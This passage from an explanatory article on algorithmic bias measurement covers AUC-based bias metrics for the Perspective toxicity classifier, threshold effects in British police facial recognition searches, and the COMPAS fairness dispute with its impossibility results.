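Borkan and colleagues used the metrics to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples to reduce its bias. They began with the template sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative AEG, first version | Negative AEG, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
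| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The first version scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence without the word in more than half of pairs. The sixth version put 91% of these pairs in the right order. But the negative AEG hardly changed. Its value of 0.45 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" still scored higher than a harmless sentence without it in about 95% of pairs. Retraining had moved the model most of the way from pattern B to pattern A.

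With the improvement, a site with a well-chosen threshold would avoid many false positives, but in a moderation queue sorted by score, harmless comments about gay people would still come before other harmless ones. The AEGs also showed changes that the AUCs did not. For "bisexual" and "black", the upward shift in the scores of harmless sentences grew slightly, while the BPSN AUC was nearly perfect in both versions.

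The team then used its 1.8 million labeled real comments. For 450,000 of them, crowd workers had also selected the identities mentioned from a list. This caught references that a search for identity words would miss, such as "same-sex marriage".

Both versions did worse on real comments than on templates, and their performance varied more between groups. On comments of fewer than 100 characters, the sixth version was better for most groups and on most metrics. Results on the whole collection changed much less, probably because Jigsaw had added most of the extra harmless examples to the short comments, where the original imbalance was greatest. Even on short comments, results did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples, such as Black and Asian people. This is further evidence that the training data had caused much of the bias.

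The kind of bias also differed between the templates and real comments. For "gay" and "homosexual" in the templates, both AEGs were positive, as in an upward shift. On real comments, the negative AEG tended to be above zero and the positive AEG below it, and Subgroup AUCs were lower, which is closer to pattern E. Harmless comments about these groups scored higher than other harmless comments, but toxic comments about them tended to score lower than other toxic comments. Borkan and colleagues describe the overall result as a skew towards toxicity, which fits only the harmless comments. Subtracting a constant from the groups' scores would have corrected the scores of harmless comments but lowered those of toxic comments even further.

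The metrics can also expose a repair that exchanges one kind of error for another. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained two classifiers on 360,975 comments each, one on a mixture and the other only on comments that made little or no reference to identity groups. Their overall AUCs were almost the same, at 0.970 and 0.973. For comments about homosexuality, leaving out the identity comments raised the BPSN AUC from 0.87 to 0.94, but the BNSP AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.93 and the Subgroup AUC from 0.86 to 0.82. The model was less likely to give harmless comments about gay people high scores and more likely to overlook abuse of them. (Its training data also contained a smaller share of toxic comments, which may account for part of the change.)

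### Cross-group AUC and averages over groups

The background set contains everyone outside the subgroup. Kallus and Zhou instead compare two named groups, such as the men and women in their heart-disease example. Their cross-group AUC, xAUC(a, b), is the probability that a random positive case from group a scores higher than a random negative case from group b. If a is a subgroup and b is its background set, xAUC(a, b) is the BNSP AUC and xAUC(b, a) is the BPSN AUC. Kallus and Zhou measure bias as the difference between the two, which is 1 − 8/9, or 0.11, in the worked example. The difference is zero in pattern E, where both values fall equally, so it can indicate a shift but not poor separation.

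Another example is a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It separated high earners from low earners slightly better among Black people (AUC 0.923) than among white people (0.898). But a high-earning Black person scored higher than a low-earning white person in 86.5% of pairs, while a high-earning white person scored higher than a low-earning Black person in 94.4%.

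Kallus and Zhou also suggest looking at how the errors are distributed over individuals. In the worked example, the harmless subgroup comments at 0.4 and 0.5 score lower than all three toxic background comments, while the one at 0.65 scores lower than only two of them. That one comment accounts for the whole reduction in the BPSN AUC. Kallus and Zhou also urge caution when groups have different base rates. Cross-group AUC compares random members of each group who have a given outcome, however common that outcome is in the group, and calling a difference unfair assumes that this is the right comparison.

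Researchers have since used these measures as targets for training and correcting models. *FairPOT* (2025) requires the difference between cross-group AUCs to stay below a chosen tolerance. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) aims to keep all within-group and cross-group AUCs close to the overall AUC even when some cases have the wrong group label, which is likely whenever crowd workers decide whom a comment is about.

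To organize the growing number of metrics, Czarnowska and colleagues expressed 22 of the 26 they found in the literature on language technology as a combination of a scoring function and a comparison function. The scoring function calculates something for a set of cases, and the comparison function turns the results for several sets into one number. For the positive AEG, the scoring function returns the scores of a group's toxic comments, and the comparison function counts how often one group's scores are higher than the other's. BPSN and BNSP AUC fit only if the definition allows different scoring functions for the subgroup and the background, because these metrics take toxic comments from one and harmless comments from the other.

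The choice of scoring function largely determines which biases a metric can detect. Czarnowska and colleagues tested a binary sentiment classifier and found a clear bias on sentences that mentioned cisgender people when they compared false negative rates, but none when they compared false positive rates. They advise evaluators to decide which question they want to answer and which error does more harm, then choose a few metrics to match instead of reporting them all.

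They also recommend publishing the result for each group instead of only an average. Averaging can make BPSN and BNSP AUC especially uninformative. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) averaged both metrics over the identity terms in its template sentences, and both averages were 66.62% for a standard English-language misogyny classifier. They matched because of how the metrics pair sentences. A toxic sentence with one term and a harmless sentence with another form a pair that counts towards the BNSP AUC of the first term and the BPSN AUC of the second. If every term has the same number of toxic sentences and the same number of harmless ones, the two averages cover exactly the same pairs and must be equal. They then can't distinguish a model that scores some groups too high from one that scores some groups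 too low, which was the reason for having two metrics. Averaged versions remain in use, for instance in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), which combines each of the three AUCs across groups into a generalised mean.

### Labels, small groups and the closure of Perspective

Like the simpler error rates, all five metrics depend on correct labels. Borkan and colleagues tried to reduce the risk of incorrect labels by using templates with known labels and having several people rate each real comment, but adding raters does not remove a prejudice that most of them share.

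Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found that Perspective's labels were based on a looser definition of toxicity than the one Jigsaw published. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if either condition held. Jigsaw also did not document who the raters were. Outsiders could therefore measure differences between groups but could not establish whether these came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts.

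Small groups make the values unreliable. Borkan and colleagues reported results on short comments for every group with more than 100 such comments. If 20 out of 100 comments are toxic, a measured Subgroup AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.11, by a standard approximation. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) studied the same problem for ABROCA by shuffling the group labels many times to find out how large a value chance alone would produce, then simulating how often this test would detect a real difference. With 1,000 test cases divided equally between two groups, the test reached the customary 80% chance of detection only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. When 90% of the cases belonged to one group or had the same outcome, the chance of detection remained low even with 2,000 cases. Collections of online comments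 usually have both imbalances. Evaluators could apply the same shuffling to the five metrics and disregard any pattern that appears often in the shuffled data.

Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective measurements or test it on new sentences or identity terms. Comparisons over time were already unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users keep to a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test texts. About 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

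Hartmann and colleagues preserved some of the evidence by releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The five metrics require only scores, toxicity labels and group labels, so researchers can still calculate them for any archived dataset that has both kinds of label. The archive cannot restore the two versions that Borkan and colleagues compared. It is also better suited to rank-based metrics than to tests of calibration, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a reference set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in most real discussions.

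The 1.8 million labeled comments are public, so evaluators can use them to test a successor to Perspective. One candidate is Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised, so it learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Tests against Jigsaw's labels would therefore miss any bias it learned from them.

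## How the threshold changes the bias in British police face searches

Borkan and colleagues designed their metrics for people who do not want to commit to a threshold. Police forces running face searches usually have to choose one, and in Britain the choice has affected which groups the software makes errors on and what kind of errors it makes.

A search starts from a probe, a still image of an unknown person that might come from a CCTV camera, a phone or a doorbell. The software compares the probe with every photo in a reference database and gives each pair of faces a similarity score. It returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring photos, up to some maximum number, and leaves out any that score below the threshold. Officers then look at the candidates and decide whether to investigate any of them. British forces search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photos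 of people whom police have detained. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. (The Home Office is the interior ministry.)

The person in the probe may not be in the database, so evaluators measure a separate rate for each case. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person when the database contains a photo of that person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return anyone when the database contains no photo of that person, since every candidate is then wrong. These work like the true and false positive rates of a toxicity classifier, except that they count whole searches. The false positive identification rate therefore depends on the size of the database, because each added photo is another chance of a false match.

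### A test with 401 faces

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the police search algorithm, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photos of 401 people from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 photos, nearly all of them real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photo of the person, and in 3,914 it did not.

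With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The three exceptions were images of a white woman, a Black woman and a Black man, so an evaluator who looked only at rankings would have found no bias. Rankings only compare scores within a single search, but a threshold applies the same cut-off to every search, so it will affect groups differently if one group's scores tend to be higher than another's.

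| Threshold | True positive rate, Asian | True positive rate, Black | True positive rate, white | False positive rate, Asian | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
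| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the true positive rates are within a percentage point of one another, but the false positive rates are 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, compared with 0.04% for white subjects. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminates the false positives for all groups, but the true positive rates then differ by up to 11 points, at 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

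Compared with white subjects, Asian subjects have a higher true positive rate at every threshold and a higher false positive rate at each threshold that produces any false positives. An upward shift in Asian subjects' scores would produce this pattern, though this is only a rough diagnosis. A separate threshold for Asian subjects, slightly above 0.85, would give them roughly the rates that white subjects have at 0.8.

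The fault looks different for Black subjects. Pairs of photos of different people score too high, while pairs of photos of the same person reach the very top of the scale less often. This is closer to Borkan and colleagues' pattern E, in which a group's scores cluster towards the middle. No separate threshold for Black subjects seems able to match both the false positive rate and the true positive rate that white subjects have at 0.8. At 0.85, Black subjects still have a higher false positive rate than white subjects have at 0.8 (0.6% against 0.04%), and their true positive rate is already lower (96.8% against 98.7%).

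The test photos were mostly sharp and well posed, which CCTV images often are not. True matches probably score lower on poor images, so the same threshold would miss more people in real use than in the test.

### Combined groups and separate errors

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so nearly all the false matches behind the overall rate of 5.5% for Black subjects came from searches for women. Women did not have the higher rate in every ethnic group. Among Asian subjects, the rate was 5.3% for men and 3.0% for women, although that difference could easily be due to chance. At 0.9, however, Black men had the lowest true positive rate of any combination of ethnicity and gender, at 83%, compared with 90% for Black women.

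Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made the best-known case for examining such combinations in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, using photos of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Guessing gender is a different task from finding a person, so these figures do not apply to police searches, but evaluators of either task can break down their results by race and gender together.

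In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. As in the British test, they separated differences between groups in the rate of false matches (false positive differentials) from differences in the rate of missed matches (false negative differentials). False positive rates could differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred, as CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) also notes, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

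### Who bears each error

False positives and false negatives also affect different people. A false match harms someone in the reference database, who may become a suspect in a police investigation, rather than the unknown person in the probe. According to the National Physical Laboratory, most candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so a false match in a search for a Black woman will usually be another Black woman. A missed match mainly harms the police and the victims of the crime, and may benefit the person the police are looking for. But when police are searching for a missing person or trying to identify someone who has died, a lower true positive rate for a demographic group means that group gets a worse service.

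The number of false matches for a group also depends on how often police search for its members. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 for a set of probes with the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested by the police. The first column of the table below comes from the arrest numbers the laboratory used, and the second gives the share of false matches in which the top candidate belonged to the group.

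| Group | Share of probes | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

With equal numbers of probes from every group, Black women would be 37% of the false top candidates instead of 9%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of probes can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. The algorithm's contribution is still visible in the table, where Black women's share of false candidates is about nine times their share of searches, and white men's is less than half of theirs.

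### How much "100 times" means

Public discussion of the test has mostly used ratios. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reported that, at certain settings, the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, repeated a figure of 100 times for Asian faces compared with white faces. Both ratios come from the 0.8 threshold, where the false positive rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, and 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces.

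The denominators of these ratios are based on very few false matches. White people were 168 of the 401 subjects, so they would account for about 1,640 of the 3,914 searches with no true match if the searches were evenly spread. Since 0.04% of 1,640 is less than one, the white rate probably comes from a single false match. A second would have cut the ratio for Asian and white faces to about 50, and with none the ratio would have been infinite. The laboratory's standard error for the white rate, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved it, is as large as the rate.

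The rate for Black women is more reliable, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 5% to 15%. The roughly 590 searches covered only 60 Black women, and the range is about twice as wide as it would be if the searches were independent, probably because the same faces tend to attract false matches repeatedly. The whole range is still far above the rate for white women, so the test establishes a large gap, but it cannot establish the ratio between the two rates.

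The ratio also changes with the threshold, and not in the direction one might expect.

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Difference, in points | Ratio | Sample size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 | undefined | 355 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 | 99 | 51 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 | 5 | 11 |

The last column applies a measure from Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*. They propose to measure bias by the number of cases a statistical test would need to detect it, so that a small number means a large bias. For two error rates ε₁ and ε₂ the number is

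N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²,

where z_α and z_β are constants set by how often the test may raise a false alarm and how often it may miss a real difference. The table uses a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, and treats searches as independent.

As the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the bias appears to shrink to a twentieth of its size when measured by the ratio, but to grow when measured by the difference or the sample size. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues found similar conflicts in published results for five face-recognition algorithms. When they compared Asian women with Asian men, the algorithm with the largest difference in error rates (14.8 points) had the smallest ratio (1.7). They warn that a measure's behaviour near zero error matters more as algorithms improve, and that is where ratios are least stable. The difference is probably better for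 judging harm, because it gives the number of extra false matches per hundred searches. The ratio is a useful addition if readers also see the counts.

### Three definitions of an equitable system

The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if it meets any one of three conditions, one of which is that performance does not vary between groups. At a threshold of 0.9, the false positive rates met this condition because there were no false positives. But if the searches were independent, finding no false positives in 3,914 of them would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. For Black women, the limit would be about 0.5% because there were fewer searches. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which makes false matches more likely at any given threshold.

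A system can have equal false positive rates across groups and still perform badly. With no threshold, every search for a person who is not in the database returns a full list of wrong candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group.

The laboratory also considers a system equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. This criterion guards against reading too much into chance differences, but a system can meet it more easily when there is less data. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory judged that the variation in false positive rates was not significant. The rates imply about seven false matches in searches for Black women and none in about 1,640 searches for white people. A larger study might well have found a significant difference.

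Some of the differences found could also be due to chance. The laboratory ran many tests, each with a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and did not correct for the number of tests because doing so would have made real differences easier to miss. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black subjects at a threshold of 0.9 has a p-value of 0.033, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The simplest correction for three comparisons between ethnic groups would require a p-value below 0.017. The evidence that Asian subjects had higher true positive rates than the other two groups is much stronger.

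The remaining condition is that any variation has no real consequences for the people affected when police use the system. This condition comes closest to what people care about, but the test could not show whether it was met. The laboratory examined only the algorithm's output, and the consequences of a false match depend on what officers do with it. Checking this condition would require records of how many people in each group police questioned or arrested after a false match.

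### The threshold the police chose

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the chiefs received a review by the laboratory in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

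That fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because potential matches include false ones. Suppose the higher threshold let through no false matches. If it found 92% of the people who were in the database, as the threshold of 0.9 did in the laboratory, only about 15% of searches would have had a correct match to find, and most of the lists returned under the lower threshold would have contained only the wrong people. But if police images were so poor that the higher threshold found only 30%, about 47% of searches would have had a correct match to find, and forces would have lost many real leads. The complaint about lost leads fits both cases, and the police could tell them apart only by knowing how many of the lost matches were correct.

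The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use in late 2025. The Home Office said that, at the operational setting, the algorithm returned the true match in over 99% of searches when one existed. In the laboratory's results, the true positive rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same test, the police were probably using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positive rates are large. The Home Office itself described the algorithm as more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances".

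The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had not known either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Home Office responded to the criticism by saying that people check the results. Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and both a trained operator and an investigating officer must examine it before anyone acts on it. This defence amounts to a claim that the algorithm's bias has no real consequences, and it depends on officers doing the checks. Police also reissued their training and guidance, and the ministry asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

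The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, weaken that claim. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectors found officers had in some cases relied on potential matches without sufficient checks. Police did not always record their searches, and forces had kept custody photos that they should have deleted, which exposed people who should not have been in the database to false matches. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the earlier 56%, although the two figures may not cover the same searches.

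There is little evidence of harm to individuals. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, but records are incomplete, so this is weak evidence that none occurred. The human rights group Liberty later told the Joint Committee on Human Rights of allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after facial recognition errors.

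### A new algorithm and a new law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA, and the laboratory has tested that algorithm too. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the new algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant demographic variation at some settings. This finding applies only to those settings. The laboratory also found no significant variation in the Cognitec algorithm's false positives at a setting of 0.85, and police chiefs gave up a higher threshold when it produced fewer leads.

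The Joint Committee on Human Rights raised this point with the Home Secretary in March 2026. It asked whether the police had to use the settings without significant bias or could use others, and what guidance applied. It also asked whether forces outside the pilot of the new algorithm were still using the old one, and how many people police had arrested after a mistaken identification.

On November 4, 2026, the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it would introduce a statutory framework for facial recognition and similar technologies, with an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Two weeks later, William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation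 response* (2026). He was waiting for the details in a forthcoming Police Reform Bill, including how national technical standards would be developed and who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was acceptable.

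## Why tests of the COMPAS reoffending score disagreed

The best-known argument about bias in a model concerned COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. This argument was harder to settle than the one over British face searches, which was largely about which threshold the police should use, because both sides could accept the same data, threshold and counts and still reach opposite conclusions. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software converts their answers into a score from 1 to 10. The developer, Northpointe, describes scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

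Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica, that COMPAS was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents the evidence. The journalists matched scores to public criminal records and counted a defendant as a reoffender if the records showed a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated every medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

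| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Prevalence of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

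ProPublica emphasised the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. The false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants under the definition some critics favoured, which counts only high scores as positive.

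Northpointe replied that the program was fair because defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed from ProPublica's data that these rates were similar for every threshold from 4 upwards, and roughly equal at each individual score. The program also ranked defendants equally well within each race. In a random pair of defendants of the same race, the one who reoffended sooner had the higher score about 62% of the time, for both Black and white defendants.

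ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes. ProPublica divided the 805 false positives among Black defendants by the number of Black defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe's measure divides the 1,369 true positives among Black defendants by the number of Black defendants with a medium or high score.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

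*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) divides criteria like these into three families by what the groups must have in common. The last column of the table applies each family to ProPublica's counts.

| Family | Requirement | Test at one threshold | COMPAS, Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Both groups have the same distribution of scores | Equal share marked positive | 59% and 35% |
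| Separation | People with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group | Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates | 45% and 23%; 28% and 48% |
| Sufficiency | People with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group | Equal positive predictive value, and equal reoffending among people marked negative | 63% and 59%; 35% and 29% |

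Demographic parity is an independence criterion. Calibration within each group is a stricter form of sufficiency, because it also requires the score to equal the probability of the outcome. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so critics could only test whether defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both races.

COMPAS clearly fails independence and separation. It comes close to sufficiency, but taking the arrest records at face value, Black defendants with a low score reoffended more often than white defendants with a low score, by six percentage points. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large in groups of this size. The gap is in the opposite direction to the one ProPublica's finding might suggest. If the program simply added a point or two to every Black defendant's score, Black defendants would reoffend less often than white defendants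 with the same score.

### Why the error rates could not match

Let p be a group's prevalence, PPV its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. True positives then make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and false positives a share (1 − p) × FPR. Among the people whom the model marks positive, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Setting the two shares in that ratio and dividing by 1 − p gives

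FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different prevalences, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The model marks 300 of them, and since these are 60% of the people it marks, it also marks 200 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 200/500, or 0.40. In the second group, 300 people reoffend, and the model marks 180 of them along with 120 people who do not. The false positive rate is 120/700, or 0.17.

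The identity also shows how much each factor contributed to the COMPAS gap. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in prevalence, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV. If the two groups had the same PPV and false negative rate as white defendants did, the false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants.

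COMPAS cannot have both equal positive predictive values (PPVs) and equal error rates for Black and white defendants, so Chouldechova compares the trade-offs. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level while keeping PPV at 59% would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%, so most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend would have been given low scores. She suggests that unequal PPVs may sometimes be the better choice, since even a small difference allows many more combinations of error rates. But making both Black error rates exactly equal to the white ones would require a large difference, with a medium or high score meaning a 70% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and 59% for a white one.

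Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It applies to the scores themselves, so it needs no threshold. The three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who reoffend, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. All three can hold only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

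The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not, with both averages equal across groups. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its prevalence, so in each group

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, or p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y.

If x is less than 1, this means that p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so prevalence must be the same too. If x equals 1, then y must be 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when the data are close to one of these two exceptions. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

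Smola and Smola extend the conflict to every pair of families when prevalence differs between groups. A score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome. Only a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. In the 1960s and 1970s, long before COMPAS, researchers who studied educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all hold at once.

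### One threshold and unequal error rates

These results leave open which criterion a court should give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that comparing error rates was a mistake, because these rates can differ between groups even when a court treats people with the same risk the same way.

Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk of reoffending and detains anyone whose risk is above 50%. The two invented groups below have 1,000 members each, and every member has a risk of either 20% or 60%.

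| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People with a 60% risk (all detained) | 500 | 200 |
| Detained people who would not have reoffended | 200 | 80 |
| All people who would not have reoffended | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court applies one rule and estimates everyone's risk correctly, yet the first group's false positive rate is three times the second's. This happens because more members of the first group have a risk only slightly above the threshold. Many of these people are false positives, since 40% of people with a 60% risk will not reoffend, compared with 5% of people with a 95% risk. Economists call the people at the threshold the margin. Error rates also depend on everyone further away, a problem known as infra-marginality.

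The objection also weakens Northpointe's defence, because PPV depends on the spread of risks above the threshold. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* gives the example of a bank that lends to every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other 64% do, although the bank applied the same threshold to both.

Corbett-Davies and Goel then estimated each Broward defendant's risk of arrest for a violent crime. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested for one, so the two groups' estimated risks had different distributions. With a single detention threshold of 25%, the false positive rates were unequal. Equalising them with the least overall loss would take a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the rest of its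 argument requires this order.) A court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups, since victims of violent crime often come from the offender's community.

A false positive rate can also fall because a model gets worse. If the court in the invented example ignored the differences between members of the first group, it would estimate each member's risk at 40%, detain none of them and have a false positive rate of zero for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants in the Broward data, progressively combining more of them and giving them their average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

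The same trick can hide discrimination from a test of sufficiency. With a threshold of 30%, the less informed court would detain all 1,000 members of the first group, including the 500 whose true risk was 20%. Its estimate of 40% would still be correct for the group as a whole. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank that looked only at postcodes could give applicants calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy Black applicants in high-risk areas.

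### The burden of errors and the record of arrests

Infra-marginality explains how a gap in error rates can arise under an even-handed rule, but the gap still harms the people it disadvantages. Chouldechova calculates the effect of a policy that gives a harsher penalty to everyone with a medium or high score. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the races is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were a year in jail, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants among those who did not reoffend, and 2.4 months more among those who did.

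Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that using a single threshold means treating errors as equally harmful for everyone, and that separate thresholds might be justified if detaining Black defendants did more social harm than detaining white defendants.

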